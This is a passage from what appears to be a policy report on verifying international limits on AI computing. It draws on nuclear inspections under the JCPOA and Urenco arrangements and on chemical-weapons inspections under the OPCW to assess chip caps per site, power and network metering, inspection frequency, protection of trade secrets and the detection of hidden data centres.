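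A new site cap would also leave many owners with more chips than the limit allowed. Storing the surplus on site, as Iran did in Hall B, would give much less warning than it did with centrifuges. Albright and Burkhard assumed that Iran could reinstall two IR-1 cascades a month, or roughly 350 machines. Nvidia said in 2024 that the AI company xAI began training on its 100,000-chip cluster 19 days after the first rack arrived. If an owner kept 10,000 spare racked chips beside a capped hall of 10,000, it could probably double the site's capacity within days of breaking the seals. Sending the surplus to other monitored sites would be safer if a national ceiling applied. It would also suit owners better, since chips lose value quickly and owners don't want to pay for idle ones.

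### The enrichment monitor and its missing equivalent

Counting centrifuges does not show how far they are enriching the uranium. Inspectors used to measure this by sending gas samples to a laboratory, which could take weeks. In January 2016 the IAEA began using at Natanz an on-line enrichment monitor that continuously measures the gas as it flows through a pipe.

The monitor relies on radioactive decay. More than half of all decays of uranium-235 release a gamma ray with an energy of 186 kiloelectronvolts, which a detector on the outside of the pipe can pick out. The number of rays depends on how much uranium-235 is in front of the detector. That amount rises if the gas is more enriched, but it also rises if there is simply more gas. Other sensors therefore measure the pressure and temperature, which show how much uranium of both kinds the pipe contains. The enrichment is then

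E = K × (R − B) × T / P,

where R is the count of gamma rays per second and B is the part of it that comes from uranium stuck to the pipe walls and other background. T is the temperature measured from absolute zero, P is the pressure, and K is a constant that inspectors find by calibrating the instrument.

Suppose a pipe 10 cm wide carries the gas at a twentieth of atmospheric pressure. A 10 cm length of it contains about 0.37 grams of uranium, which gives off about 630 of these gamma rays a second at 3.67 percent enrichment and about 855 at 5 percent. If the operator halves the pressure, both rates halve, but the formula still gives the right enrichment. The detector catches only a small share of the rays, so it has to count for a while to get a precise figure.

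Under Annex I, the readings went automatically to an IAEA working space inside each nuclear site. The monitor covers only the pipe it sits on, so an operator could defeat it by sending gas through another one. The IAEA dealt with this risk by combining the monitor with seals, cameras and frequent visits. Uranium that builds up on the pipe wall can also distort the reading unless someone recalibrates the instrument. The reading is still valuable because Iran could not stop uranium-235 from emitting gamma rays.

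Chips give off nothing comparable, since training a model and running one both consist mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers. The nearest physical sign is electricity use. Large data centres already meter their power, and inspectors could install their own sealed meter on the supply.

Metering a site's electricity gives a fairly good check on its size. Ten thousand H100s need about 14 megawatts, so an owner who declared that many but drew 28 megawatts would have to explain the difference. But computing capacity per megawatt depends on the model of chip, much as enrichment capacity depended on the model of centrifuge. Nvidia's later B200 does more than twice the work of an H100 for about 40 percent more power, so 14 megawatts of B200s would amount to roughly 16,000 H100-equivalents. An owner could also run chips below full power, which usually reduces speed proportionally less than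 electricity use, or hide demand by using batteries and generators that the meter does not cover. Inspectors would have to trace the cables to the building and base the power limit on the most efficient chips on the market.

Power use is a worse guide to what the chips are doing. In a large training run, thousands of chips tend to work and pause together, and Meta reported swings of tens of megawatts. Serving customers gives a smoother pattern because their requests arrive separately. A monitor might learn to tell the two apart, but the swings can damage the electricity grid, so developers already have software that gives waiting chips pointless work. An operator could use the same software to disguise training as serving customers.

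The difficulty of verifying how chips are used is a strong argument for capping a site's size instead. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report led from Oxford, Harack, Trager and colleagues judged that states could not yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but could after five years of serious effort. Their scheme would need purpose-built verification hardware inside data centres, and a shared data centre, checked by both sides, to process the evidence without revealing secrets. A limit on the number of chips would not have to wait for the new hardware, since inspectors could enforce most of it by counting.

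### How often inspectors would have to visit

For fifteen years, the IAEA could visit Natanz and Fordow daily on request. Within nine months, Iran also had to raise the number of designated inspectors, those it had cleared to work there, to between 130 and 150, and give them long-term visas and working space at the sites. Hibbs and Persbo (2015) noted in *Verification in Iran* that Iran's visa restrictions had until then shut out inspectors from some, mostly Western, countries. The new rule opened the list to most nationalities but still let Iran exclude Americans, because the two countries had no diplomatic relations.

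Only some of the designated inspectors are in the country at any one time. Yukiya Amano, then head of the IAEA, said in 2017 that inspectors were spending 3,000 days a year in Iran, which works out at about eight people on an average day, and that the agency had placed some 2,000 seals there. Hibbs and Persbo reported that checks in Iran had cost about €12 million in 2013, more than in any country except Japan, and that Amano expected the agreement to cost about €1 million a month. Cost would probably not be the obstacle for AI. At the price Scher and colleagues give, 10,000 H100s would cost about $310 million, and checks as expensive as Iran's would cost the owner about 5 percent of that a year.

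From 2016 to 2018, the IAEA reported every quarter that Iran was keeping to the limits on centrifuges, enrichment and uranium stocks. In May 2018, Iran had 123.9 kg of enriched uranium, against a limit of 202.8 kg (the uranium content of 300 kg of hexafluoride). The one clear problem concerned heavy water, which Iran needed for a reactor that the agreement required it to redesign. Annex I estimated Iran's needs at 130 tonnes and required it to offer the rest for export. Inspectors measured 130.9 tonnes in February 2016 and 130.1 tonnes that November, and Iran shipped some abroad each time. Detecting such small excesses is good evidence that the measurements worked. But in its early reports, the agency said only that the uranium stock was below the limit, without giving the amount, so outsiders had to rely on the agency's judgment.

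The OPCW visits declared sites much less often. The OPCW (2025) counted 28 Schedule 1 facilities in 24 countries at the end of 2024, and its inspectors visited 11 of them that year.

| Type of site | Sites open to inspection | Inspections in 2024 | Share inspected | Inspector days per inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 facilities | 28 | 11 | 39% | 21 |
| Schedule 2 plants | 229 | 42 | 18% | 18 |
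| Schedule 3 plants | 374 | 10 | 3% | 10 |
| Other chemical plants | 4,441 | 137 | 3% | 8 |

Schedule 1 facilities are about half a percent of the sites but took 10 percent of the inspector days. Inspectors recorded no uncertainty about compliance in any of the 200 inspections, although 11 raised issues that needed further attention and 108 led inspectors to ask for more information in declarations. They took and analysed samples at only six sites. Industry inspections ran at 241 a year until 2019, fell to about 80 during the pandemic and have not fully recovered. The OPCW carried out 4,891 of them between 1997 and August 2025.

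The UK government's guide for firms, *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention*, says that Schedule 1 sites get at least 24 hours' notice before inspectors reach the country. British officials meet the team, usually two to four people, at the airport and check its sealed equipment against an approved list. The team must reach the site within 12 hours. It hears a briefing of up to three hours, may take a tour, inspects the plant and compares the company's records with its declaration. Schedule 1 inspections have no time limit, while Schedule 2 inspections may last up to 96 hours. British Schedule 1 sites have been inspected every two or three years on average, consistent with the 39 percent of Schedule 1 sites inspected worldwide in 2024.

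Visits two and a half years apart would be too infrequent for AI, because a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents could finish three training runs of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in that time. The time between visits has to be much shorter than the time a violation takes. Natanz would have needed about a year to enrich enough uranium for a bomb, so daily access left a wide margin. A run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP takes a 10,000-chip site 29 days, so weekly visits would leave about three weeks to respond. Scher and colleagues propose a ban at 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, which the same site could reach in three days. Even daily visits would then give little time to respond. The largest sites would need inspectors in the building or instruments that report continuously.

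The inspection effort also depends on the number of sites. A cap low enough to give a year's warning of a 10<sup>26</sup> run would spread two million H100-equivalents over about 250 sites. One Schedule 1 inspection a year at each site, at 21 inspector days, would take more than twice the OPCW's effort on the whole chemical industry in 2024. If the cap fell to keep pace with better algorithms, about 9,000 sites would be needed two years later, and inspecting them would take more than 80 times the OPCW's 2024 effort.

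### Watching the gate

Inspectors can sometimes monitor a factory by checking only what comes out of it. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned a whole class of American and Soviet missiles, including the Soviet SS-20. The factory at Votkinsk, in Russia, was still allowed to make a longer-range missile, the SS-25, whose first stage looked very like the SS-20's. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, describes how thirty American inspectors lived beside the factory for thirteen years and watched every truck that left. Soviet inspectors did the same at a Hercules plant in Utah. The Americans later had an X-ray scanner to examine missile stages inside their canisters.

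Gate checks suited Votkinsk because a missile is too big to leave unnoticed and can leave only by road or rail. They would also work fairly well for AI chips entering a site, because racks weigh a tonne or more and adding thousands of chips would take many deliveries. A gate team could probably enforce a site's cap, but it might miss chips being taken out a few at a time, since a single chip module fits in a bag.

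A trained model leaves a data centre by cable. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which a connection of 10 gigabits per second would transfer in about 13 minutes. But inspectors could meter the traffic on the cables without reading its contents. Network operators already use equipment that does this.

Such a meter would be most useful against linked sites. If several sites trained that trillion-weight model together in the ordinary way, each might have to exchange a terabyte about every ten seconds, which requires about 800 gigabits per second. Serving ten million written answers a day, at five kilobytes each, requires less than 5 megabits per second. A limit of 100 megabits per second would therefore not slow such a text service, but each exchange between sites would take 22 hours.

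Developers can get around such a limit by letting each site work alone for a long time between exchanges and by compressing what they send. In 2024 Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion weights on chips spread over three continents, and the chips still did useful work 83 percent of the time. That model was tiny by the standards of leading companies, so the result may not carry over to the largest runs. Harack and colleagues still plan for the worst case, in which training spread over many places loses almost no efficiency. A traffic limit would also hurt services that send images or video. Sending ten million images a day, at five megabytes each, takes nearly 5 gigabits per second, which is enough to carry the terabyte exchange every half hour.

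The cabling inside a building is harder to check. Inspectors could compare the switches and cables with a declared plan, much as they check a cascade's piping, and seal the panels where cables meet. But the fast links that connect chips for training are also useful for running the largest models, so a rule might allow small linked groups. If it did, only a broken seal would show that a technician had joined two groups between visits.

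### Matching the records

Under the CWC, a state must forecast what its single small-scale facility will make, how much and for what purpose, at least 90 days before each year begins. Within 90 days after the year ends, it must report what the plant made and by what method, the ingredients, how much it used, and the largest amount it held at any time. Inspectors can check the plant against both documents through visits and on-site instruments. The OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) lists 24 states that filed forecasts for 2026, three of them (Belgium, Finland and Serbia) after the deadline.

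Records from two sources are harder to fake than records from one, because a cheat has to falsify both. Both the sending and receiving states must declare every transfer of a Schedule 1 chemical. For 2023 they declared 29 transfers, and the two sides' records agreed that 28 had taken place. Matching records gets much harder when trade is heavy. Of 807 larger transfers of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals in the same year, 567 showed discrepancies, most of which are presumably errors. AI chips sell by the million, so a register of sales would probably have many discrepancies too.

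A data centre's equivalent of the annual report is a log of chip use, which operators already keep to schedule work and bill customers. An inspector could check that all computing time is accounted for, as the IAEA does with uranium. A site with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the logs account for 6.5 million, the owner has to show that the other 700,000 were idle, and the inspector can check this independently against the power meter.

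Inspectors would also need to know whether the logged work was what the owner said it was. One method is to have the developer save copies of the model at many points during training, along with the data used between them. The inspector then repeats randomly chosen intervals on a trusted computer and checks whether the results match the saved copies. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud tested a version of this on small language models in 2023. If a developer divides a run into 1,000 intervals and falsifies 100 of them, repeating 22 gives a 90 percent chance of catching it and takes about 2 percent of the original computing.

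This method can confirm that a declared run happened as described, but it cannot rule out a second, undeclared run. It also works poorly when training resembles serving customers. A developer that improves a model by having it attempt huge numbers of tasks spends much of its computing on running the model, so a log could accurately record most of that work as "running the model".

Such errors matter more at larger sites. Hibbs and Persbo thought it unlikely that Iran could secretly divert material from a declared plant, because its plants were so small that this would take years or decades. Natanz made about 100 kg of low-enriched gas a month. If Iran had skimmed off 1 percent unnoticed, it would have needed about a century to collect the 1,250 kg for one bomb. An owner who hid 1 percent of a 100,000-chip data centre would have 1,000 chips, enough for a 10<sup>25</sup> run in 290 days. With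 1 percent of a 10,000-chip site, the same run would take eight years. A cap on each site therefore makes imperfect logs much more tolerable, as long as the meters on the cables stop owners from pooling hidden chips.

### Who would do the inspecting

Andersson Sundén and colleagues at Uppsala University analysed a database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. In two-country treaties, 95 percent of the mechanisms relied on the parties inspecting each other, as at Votkinsk. In treaties with many members, 47.4 percent of the mechanisms relied on inspectors from an international organisation, compared with 4.9 percent in two-country treaties. International organisations used remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals that send data, eight to nine times as often as states inspecting each other did. Andersson Sundén and colleagues conclude that an AI treaty with many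 members should have its own inspectorate, with continuous monitoring as the main method and visits as a backup.

The study covers few cases. The percentages fit a split of 61 two-country mechanisms and 38 others, which would make the 4.9 percent only three cases. The database records what negotiators agreed to, which is weak evidence of what worked. The proposals closest to a site cap begin with a deal between the United States and China. Going by the study's figures, such a deal would probably start with the two countries inspecting each other, and a neutral inspectorate might come later, if at all.

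The Uppsala researchers set aside the question of whether governments would ever sign such a treaty, and they name three ways in which AI differs from earlier cases:

- The same chips can train a medical model or a tool for cyberattacks, so inspectors would sometimes have to judge whether an ability is dangerous, where a chemical inspector asks only whether a substance is present.
- IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The OPCW also makes its staff leave after seven years, which already costs it expertise.
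- AI changes every 6 to 24 months, so inspectors would have to keep revising their procedures, whereas the CWC's have largely lasted since 1997.

The pay gap matters less for a site cap than for rules about use, because counting racks, checking seals and reading meters requires care and some training, but not a leading AI researcher. The speed of change is harder to avoid, because new chips would alter the conversion to H100-equivalents almost every year. The JCPOA's agreed procedure for measuring centrifuge performance is a reasonable model for handling these changes.

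They also want unusual readings to trigger inspections automatically, because states are reluctant to accuse a country with powerful allies. False alarms would be a problem. If instruments at each of 250 sites took one reading a day and 1 percent of the readings looked suspicious for innocent reasons, such as a heatwave or a large new customer, inspectors would have about 900 alarms a year to follow up. By comparison, the OPCW carried out 200 industry inspections in 2024.

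## Inspecting without exposing secrets

Inspectors can check a declared site only if its owner lets them in, and an owner who obeys the rules may still have good reason to refuse. An inspector who looks closely at a centrifuge may learn how to build one, and could pass that knowledge to a rival company or a government that wants a bomb. Abdul Qadeer Khan took centrifuge designs home to Pakistan after working for a Dutch subcontractor in the 1970s, and later admitted supplying the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Khan was an employee, but secrets can also leak through inspections. In 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the United Nations inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security services.

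AI developers arguably have more to lose from theft than centrifuge operators do, because stolen model weights are a finished product, while stolen centrifuge drawings still take years of engineering to use.

### Access to the cascade halls

Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands jointly owned the enrichment company Urenco, which ran a plant at Almelo in the Netherlands. In *Hexapartite Safeguards for Enrichment Plants*, an interview published by the US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a former IAEA official recalls that when inspectors asked to enter and the plant refused, "All hell breaks loose." From outside, inspectors could not assure anyone that the plant was not diverting uranium or enriching it too far.

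*The Hexapartite Safeguards Project* (Walker, 2017), which draws on British, German and American government papers, describes how disagreements, above all over access to sensitive areas, delayed a standard method of inspecting centrifuge plants for more than a decade. Urenco's three governments, the United States, Japan and Australia negotiated the method with the IAEA and Euratom, the European nuclear inspectorate, between 1979 and 1983. The Urenco partners also disagreed among themselves, and by late 1981 Britain and West Germany feared that the Dutch would make their own deal with the inspectors. The six governments agreed on practical measures without settling their disagreement over whether inspectors should look for undeclared material at all.

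In *Selection of Potential IAEA Inspection Strategies Involving Cascade Access*, the American team of Gordon, Stewart and colleagues (1981) started with 290 combinations of instruments, locations and access rules for inspecting a plant planned for Portsmouth, Ohio, and narrowed them to about ten. In the most open version, inspectors would install and service their own radiation monitors in the hall. In a more restrictive one, plant staff would replace sealed parts while inspectors checked the monitors remotely. An employee could also carry a sealed instrument through the hall while the inspector waited outside. But the instrument would then need a way to verify its location and that the employee was using it correctly, which Gordon and colleagues doubted was practicable. An electronic roll call of AI chips has the same problem of verifying location.

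The six governments chose a simpler arrangement, limited-frequency unannounced access. Inspectors may ask to enter the cascade hall at times the operator cannot predict, and typically get in within two hours. *Safeguards Guidance Document for Designers of Commercial Nuclear Facilities* (Durst, McGinnis and colleagues, 2009) gives the usual number of visits as 4 to 14 a year. *Safeguards at Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants* (Boyer, 2014) gives 4 to 12 for plants with a capacity below a million SWU a year, which is the amount needed to fuel about seven large reactors.

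Inside the hall, inspectors look for unreported equipment that could feed uranium in or draw it off, and for cascades connected in series. They can also measure the pipes for highly enriched uranium and wipe surfaces for traces of it. They compare the hall with reference photographs, which stay at the plant in a container sealed by both the IAEA and the national authorities. Durst and colleagues stress that the IAEA does not need to see the rotors, bearings or other internal parts. An operator could make bomb material without altering the centrifuges, but would have to change the pipes between them. Two hours' notice gives the operator time to cover a control panel, but far too little to restore a cascade's original piping.

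Plants still seldom let inspectors take gas samples in the hall and generally do not allow cameras there, and some countries refuse visits at night or on holidays. If a dozen visits a year fell at completely random times, the chance of at least one in a given 30-day period would be 1 − e<sup>−12 × 30/365</sup>, or about 63 percent. With four visits it would be 28 percent. The IAEA's goal is to detect the production of a bomb's worth of highly enriched uranium within a month, so it also needs its regular inspections of the uranium going in and out.

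At an AI site, the same schedule would work well against an owner who installed extra chips and kept them, because any later visit could find them. It would work less well against an owner who brought in 10,000 chips for a month, long enough for a run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, and then removed them.

### Brazil's screens at Resende

The two-hour rule depends on a plant being able to hide its secrets quickly, which Brazil said it could not do. Its enrichment plant at Resende, near Rio de Janeiro, uses centrifuges that the Brazilian navy designed, with two magnetic bearings instead of the usual one. Squassoni and Fite, in *Brazil as Litmus Test*, report that Brazil regarded the bearings as a commercial advantage and feared that two hours would be too short to cover them. It put panels about two metres high around the machines, and in April 2004 it stopped IAEA inspectors from seeing much of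 the equipment.

On 19 October, inspectors returned and saw the pipes and valves, while other parts stayed behind the panels. According to the Arms Control Association's *Brazil, IAEA Reach Inspection Agreement* (2005), the IAEA's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, announced an agreement in principle on 25 November and said it would allow credible inspections while protecting Brazil's commercial interests. According to Squassoni and Fite, the apparent terms let Brazil cover the bearings in the first four cascades but required it to redesign the casings for later ones, presumably so that the casings would hide the sensitive parts and inspectors could see everything else. The IAEA also planned extra seals and surveillance where uranium entered and left the cascades.

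Some outsiders did not accept Brazil's explanation. The Wisconsin Project's *Brazil's Nuclear Puzzle* suggested that the panels more likely hid the origin of the design. In 1996 Brazil had arrested Karl-Heinz Schaab, a former employee of a German firm that developed centrifuges for Urenco, and there was evidence that he and other experts had helped Brazil's programme. Brazil's science minister insisted that the technology was entirely Brazilian. Even if the sceptics were right, a copied bearing would not have meant that Brazil was diverting uranium. But a screen can hide a dangerous secret as well as an embarrassing one, so inspectors need other evidence about what is behind it.

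### Weighing uranium instead of watching it

Georges Besse II, a newer plant in France, is an example of how much inspectors can check without seeing the centrifuges. *The New Verification Approach Based on Continuous Collection and Analysis of Operational Data* (Vial, Ganzorig and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that records the weight of every uranium cylinder connected to the plant, along with readings from instruments that measure enrichment.

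The calculation works because enrichment does not create or destroy uranium-235. Suppose a plant takes in 10,000 kg of natural uranium, which contains 71.1 kg of uranium-235, and produces 1,200 kg of product and 8,800 kg of waste. If the waste is enriched to 0.25 percent, it contains 22 kg of uranium-235. The other 49.1 kg must be in the product, which is therefore about 4.1 percent enriched. If the plant also used an undeclared feed cylinder, that cylinder would get lighter as it emptied, and the totals would no longer balance.

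The operator did not want inspectors connected directly to its scales, because a continuous signal could reveal how the centrifuges perform. The two sides agreed on readings every ten minutes instead. They designed the connection so that data can leave the plant's computers but malicious software cannot get in. The IAEA began using the system in November 2020 and has since cut its inspection days there by 60 percent. Euratom did not cut its own effort, and it maintains the equipment, so an inspectorate working alone would probably save less. Inspectors still make unannounced visits to check that the readings are genuine.

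The project started in 2008 and took twelve years. AI inspectors could not afford to spend that long on one instrument.

### Covering up in chemical plants

Samples that chemical inspectors need could contain a company's unpatented product, so the general inspection rules of the Chemical Weapons Convention leave much of the handling to the host. Plant staff normally take the sample while inspectors watch, and may keep part of it. Analysis takes place on site where possible. If a sample has to leave, at least two approved laboratories analyse it. Plant staff also take any photographs that inspectors request, and each side keeps a copy.

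Stronger protections apply when one member demands a special inspection of another, often at a site that nobody has declared. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* calls these protections managed access. The host may remove papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may ask inspectors to enter only a certain number of buildings, which they choose at random. It may also limit sample analysis to checking for listed chemicals or their breakdown products. The OPCW's portable instruments can do this by comparing a sample with a library and reporting only the matches.

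A host that hides something must make every reasonable effort to show in another way that it is not a violation, perhaps by lifting part of a cover or letting an inspector look in from the doorway. This duty stops managed access from becoming a right to refuse. But hosts and inspectors can disagree about what is "reasonable", and an inspectorate cannot force a host to remove a shroud. Similar rules apply at nuclear plants, where Durst and colleagues note that too much concealment can bring the matter before the IAEA's board.

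These methods can miss violations. An instrument that reports only listed chemicals will miss a new, unlisted nerve agent. Inspecting buildings at random works if violations are widespread, but if only one of 20 buildings contains a violation, an inspector who enters 5 has a 25 percent chance of choosing it.

The OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* sets rules for handling what inspectors learn. Inspectors may ask only for what they need and may not record anything irrelevant that they happen to see. Plans and photographs of a site can be kept locked up there. Staff sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave, and their duty not to disclose secrets also continues after their work ends. The director-general must investigate alleged leaks and can punish staff, and in serious cases the organisation may waive their legal immunity. However, the organisation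 is not liable for leaks by its staff, so a company that lost a valuable formula could not claim compensation from it.

The JCPOA relied on the same principle. Under paragraph 74 of its Annex I, the IAEA was to "take every precaution to protect commercial, technological and industrial secrets" and keep its requests for access to the minimum necessary. A protocol published by the UK government (2024) uses the same phrase, so Iran received a standard assurance.

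Punishing leaks would be a weak safeguard for AI. A model's weights cannot be recovered once someone has copied them, and the most valuable research ideas may be out of date long before a five-year secrecy agreement ends. Never giving inspectors access to such information would be much safer.

### What a site cap would reveal

Inspectors checking a site cap can do most of their work without it.

| Information | Needed for a site cap? | What it could reveal | How to limit the exposure |
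|---|---|---|---|
| Number and model of chips | Yes | The owner's computing power and buying plans | Publish only whether the site is under its cap |
| Electricity use | Yes, as a check on the count | When large training runs start and stop | Record averages over ten minutes or longer |
| Cables between chips | Yes, if the rule limits linked groups | The design of the network | Keep reference photographs on site under joint seal |
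| Traffic leaving the building | Yes, to detect linked sites | Roughly how busy the service is | Measure the volume without reading the contents |
| Weights, training data, code and customers' messages | No | The product itself, and private information | Give inspectors no connection to the machines |

Averaging the electricity readings would hide the swings, often lasting only seconds, from which a rival could learn something about how a company trains its models. It would also remove some of the evidence that training was taking place, but inspectors do not need that evidence to enforce a site cap.

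Limiting how much data can leave a site also protects its secrets. A meter that sent a two-byte reading every ten minutes would send about 105 kilobytes a year. At that rate, even a meter that a spy had tampered with would take more than nine million years to send out a one-terabyte model. The limit protects research ideas less well, since a description of a new training method might fit into a few kilobytes. Owners would therefore want to examine every device, as hosts do with chemical inspectors' equipment. Inspectors could bring several identical meters, choose one at random for use, and let the owner take apart any of the others.

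Custom chips would be harder to assess. Inspectors can look up the speed of an Nvidia chip, but some companies design their own chips and may not want to publish the details. An agreed test program could measure a chip's speed without exposing its design, much as the JCPOA provided for measuring centrifuges. Because an owner could slow the chip down during the test, inspectors would also need to estimate its maximum speed from its size, power use and manufacturing process.

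At a military site, even the number of chips may be secret. Harack and colleagues assume that intelligence agencies and armed forces will use AI for sensitive work and that a future treaty may have to cover that work. Exempting military sites would make inspections easier to negotiate, but governments could then put their largest training runs there.

### Checking a computation without seeing it

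An agreement that limited what chips may do would require checking information that a site cap does not. Harack and colleagues designed a scheme to do this, with purpose-built hardware in each data centre and a shared data centre for the secret data. A simple device is easier to trust than a general-purpose computer because it has fewer places to hide a fault. Inspectors need to know that the device will not approve false evidence, and the owner needs to know that it will not leak secrets.

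In one possible design, the device records a short fingerprint of each portion of data that moves between the chips, calculated so that any change to the data would change the fingerprint. Nobody can reconstruct the data from the fingerprints. Inspectors later pick a few fingerprints at random, and the owner sends the matching data, encrypted, to the shared data centre. Computers there check the data against the fingerprints, repeat that part of the calculation and report only whether the result agrees with the owner's declaration.

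If the shared centre gave a thousand yes-or-no answers a year, it would release only 125 bytes of information. But the owner would have to send its secret data to a building that a rival had helped to equip. Attacks like TEE.fail need physical access, so the shared centre would need guards from both sides as well as good encryption.

Repeating the calculation can also give slightly different results, because chips round off numbers at every step and the rounding depends on the order in which the numbers are added. The checker has to allow for these differences, so a cheater could hide small changes. The fingerprints cover only the connections that the device monitors, so inspectors would still have to count the chips and trace the cables.

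Harack and colleagues' five-year estimate applies to data centres. For weapons and other mobile devices, they expect only limited verification even after five years. Their optimism about data centres rests partly on the internet, where cryptography already lets strangers verify each other's messages on a huge scale. This is good evidence that the mathematics works, but weaker evidence that two hostile governments can agree on a building and its hardware, since most internet users do not suspect the manufacturer of their computer.

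The company audits that Dean and Larsen and Lifland propose could start sooner, but a company may well show an auditor records that its government would not show a rival power's inspectors.

### Baker's case from nuclear arms control

Mauricio Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) made an early case that AI agreements could be verified. After reviewing three types of nuclear agreement, Baker argued that preparation could reduce the foreseeable verification problems with AI to a level that nuclear inspectors had managed before. The argument mainly concerned AI development that uses thousands of specialised chips. Governments would need affordable, secure ways to check hardware without exposing private information. They would also need to set up an incomplete system early, with the legal powers and precedents to close its gaps quickly once the political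 will existed.

The history of enrichment plants supports the advice to start early, since access rules took more than a decade to settle and Brazil reopened the argument twenty years later. Privacy research has advanced since 2023, and the Oxford design is a much more detailed answer to Baker's first requirement. Better algorithms and training spread over several sites have weakened the assumption about thousands of chips. Baker's comparison still works well for counting the hardware at a large site but is less convincing as a guide to what the hardware is doing.

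### What inspectors can check from outside the chips

Inspectors can count the chips and check the power supply and connections without seeing what the chips compute. They cannot tell from these checks whether the owner is training a model or serving customers, which methods its researchers use, or what a finished model can do.

A limit on the size of training runs falls somewhere in between, because the number of chips sets the shortest time a run could take. A 10,000-chip site needs about eight years to reach 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, the threshold above which Miotti and colleagues and Aguirre propose banning training runs. Counting chips and metering cables would be enough to show that such a site, working alone, had not broken the ban. Scher and colleagues' ban at 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP is much harder to check because the same site could reach it in three days. Capping each site at 100 chips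 would lengthen that to 290 days, but it would spread two million H100-equivalents over 20,000 sites. A lower threshold would require inspectors to know more about the computation itself, which is what owners most want to keep secret.

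## Guarding against hidden sites

Inspectors can count chips and trace cables only at sites they know about, so a state that meant to break a limit would have good reason to do it at a hidden one. In 2015 Hibbs and Persbo noted that countries seeking nuclear weapons had mostly kept the forbidden work out of inspected plants. They thought that if Iran cheated, it would more likely build a secret supply chain, from uranium ore to enriched gas, than use inspected plants. Iran had already started both of its enrichment plants in secret. An opposition group exposed Natanz in 2002, as Wasil and colleagues recount, and Western intelligence agencies found Fordow.

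### The discovery of Fordow

On 21 September 2009, Iran told the IAEA in a letter that it was building a second enrichment plant. Four days later, the leaders of the United States, Britain and France announced at a summit in Pittsburgh that Iran had been building it covertly for years. American officials said intelligence agencies had been watching the site for some time, and that Iran had probably written the letter because it had learned they were watching. The agencies have never fully explained how they spotted the plant.

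Fordow, near the city of Qom, had room for about 3,000 centrifuges. President Obama said that its size did not fit a peaceful programme, and the arithmetic supports him. 3,000 IR-1 centrifuges, each producing 0.9 SWU a year, would have needed about 50 years to enrich one year's fuel for a large power reactor. They could have made enough weapon-grade uranium for one bomb in about two years from natural uranium, or in six to seven months from low-enriched uranium brought from Natanz.

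Inspectors first entered the plant in late October 2009 and found it at an advanced stage of construction, with no centrifuges in place. Iran said it had chosen the site in 2007 as a backup in case someone bombed Natanz. Satellite images suggested that work had begun between 2002 and 2004, stopped, and resumed in 2006. Iran did not start enriching uranium there until late 2011, so other governments had about two years to respond, far longer than if the agencies had found a working plant.

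Iran and the IAEA also disagreed about whether the secrecy had broken any rule. The original version of the reporting rule, Code 3.1, required a state to send the IAEA a new plant's design at least 180 days before nuclear material arrived, so a government could build the whole plant in secret before then. A modified version requires a state to report a plant as soon as it decides to build one. Iran accepted the modified version in 2003 and announced in 2007 that it was going back to the old one. The IAEA said Iran could not do that alone. The JCPOA made Iran apply the modified version, but Iran stopped in February 2021, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026).

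When a plant must be declared early, a half-built, undeclared plant is already a violation, so its builder has no excuse. Early notice doesn't help inspectors find hidden plants, however. An AI agreement could easily adopt the same rule, because owners have to arrange power and order equipment long before a data centre opens and could declare it at that stage.

### Following parts, uranium and purchases

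Under the JCPOA, the IAEA would help guard against another hidden plant like Fordow, alongside intelligence agencies' own searches, by tracking the things that any centrifuge plant needs. A hidden plant would need about 6,000 IR-1 centrifuges and six tonnes of natural uranium to make enough highly enriched uranium for one bomb in a year. Each IR-1 rotor has four thin tubes joined by three bellows, so the builders would need about 24,000 tubes and 18,000 bellows. With the much more powerful IR-6, about 820 centrifuges would be enough.

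| What a hidden plant needs | How the JCPOA tracked it | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Rotor tubes and bellows | Numbered inventory, seals and cameras | 20 years |
| Machines that make tubes and bellows | Declared locations, continuous monitoring | 20 years |
| Natural uranium | Monitoring of all ore concentrate as far as the conversion plant | 25 years |
| Imported equipment and materials | Approval of each purchase, checks on its use | 10 years |

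Counting tubes would have been of limited use if Iran could secretly make more, so the annex published by the EEAS also covered three kinds of manufacturing equipment. Flow-forming machines squeeze a thick metal cylinder against a spinning core until it becomes a long, thin tube. Filament-winding machines wrap carbon fibre around a core to make the stronger rotors of advanced centrifuges. The cores, called mandrels, give the tubes their exact shape. Iran had to declare where it kept all this equipment, and the IAEA could monitor it continuously to check that Iran used it only to make parts for permitted centrifuges.

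The uranium check began with ore concentrate, or yellowcake, a powder that mills extract from uranium ore and conversion plants turn into the gas that centrifuges need. For 25 years, the IAEA could verify how much concentrate Iran produced or imported, and that all of it went to the conversion plant at Isfahan or to any plant that replaced it. The six tonnes of uranium needed for one bomb are contained in about seven tonnes of concentrate, which a single lorry could carry. Occasional visits to a mine would be a poor defence against one missing load, so the annex also provided for seals and cameras.

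Before 2003, much of Iran's nuclear and missile work relied on goods it bought secretly through front companies, universities and diplomats, according to the Washington Institute's *Iran’s Procurement Channel*. Under the JCPOA, purchases from abroad went through the procurement channel. The seller's government had to send a proposal to the UN Security Council, as the Procurement Working Group's *Information on the Procurement Channel* (2017) explains. The group assessed the proposal for the Joint Commission, which then made a recommendation to the Council.

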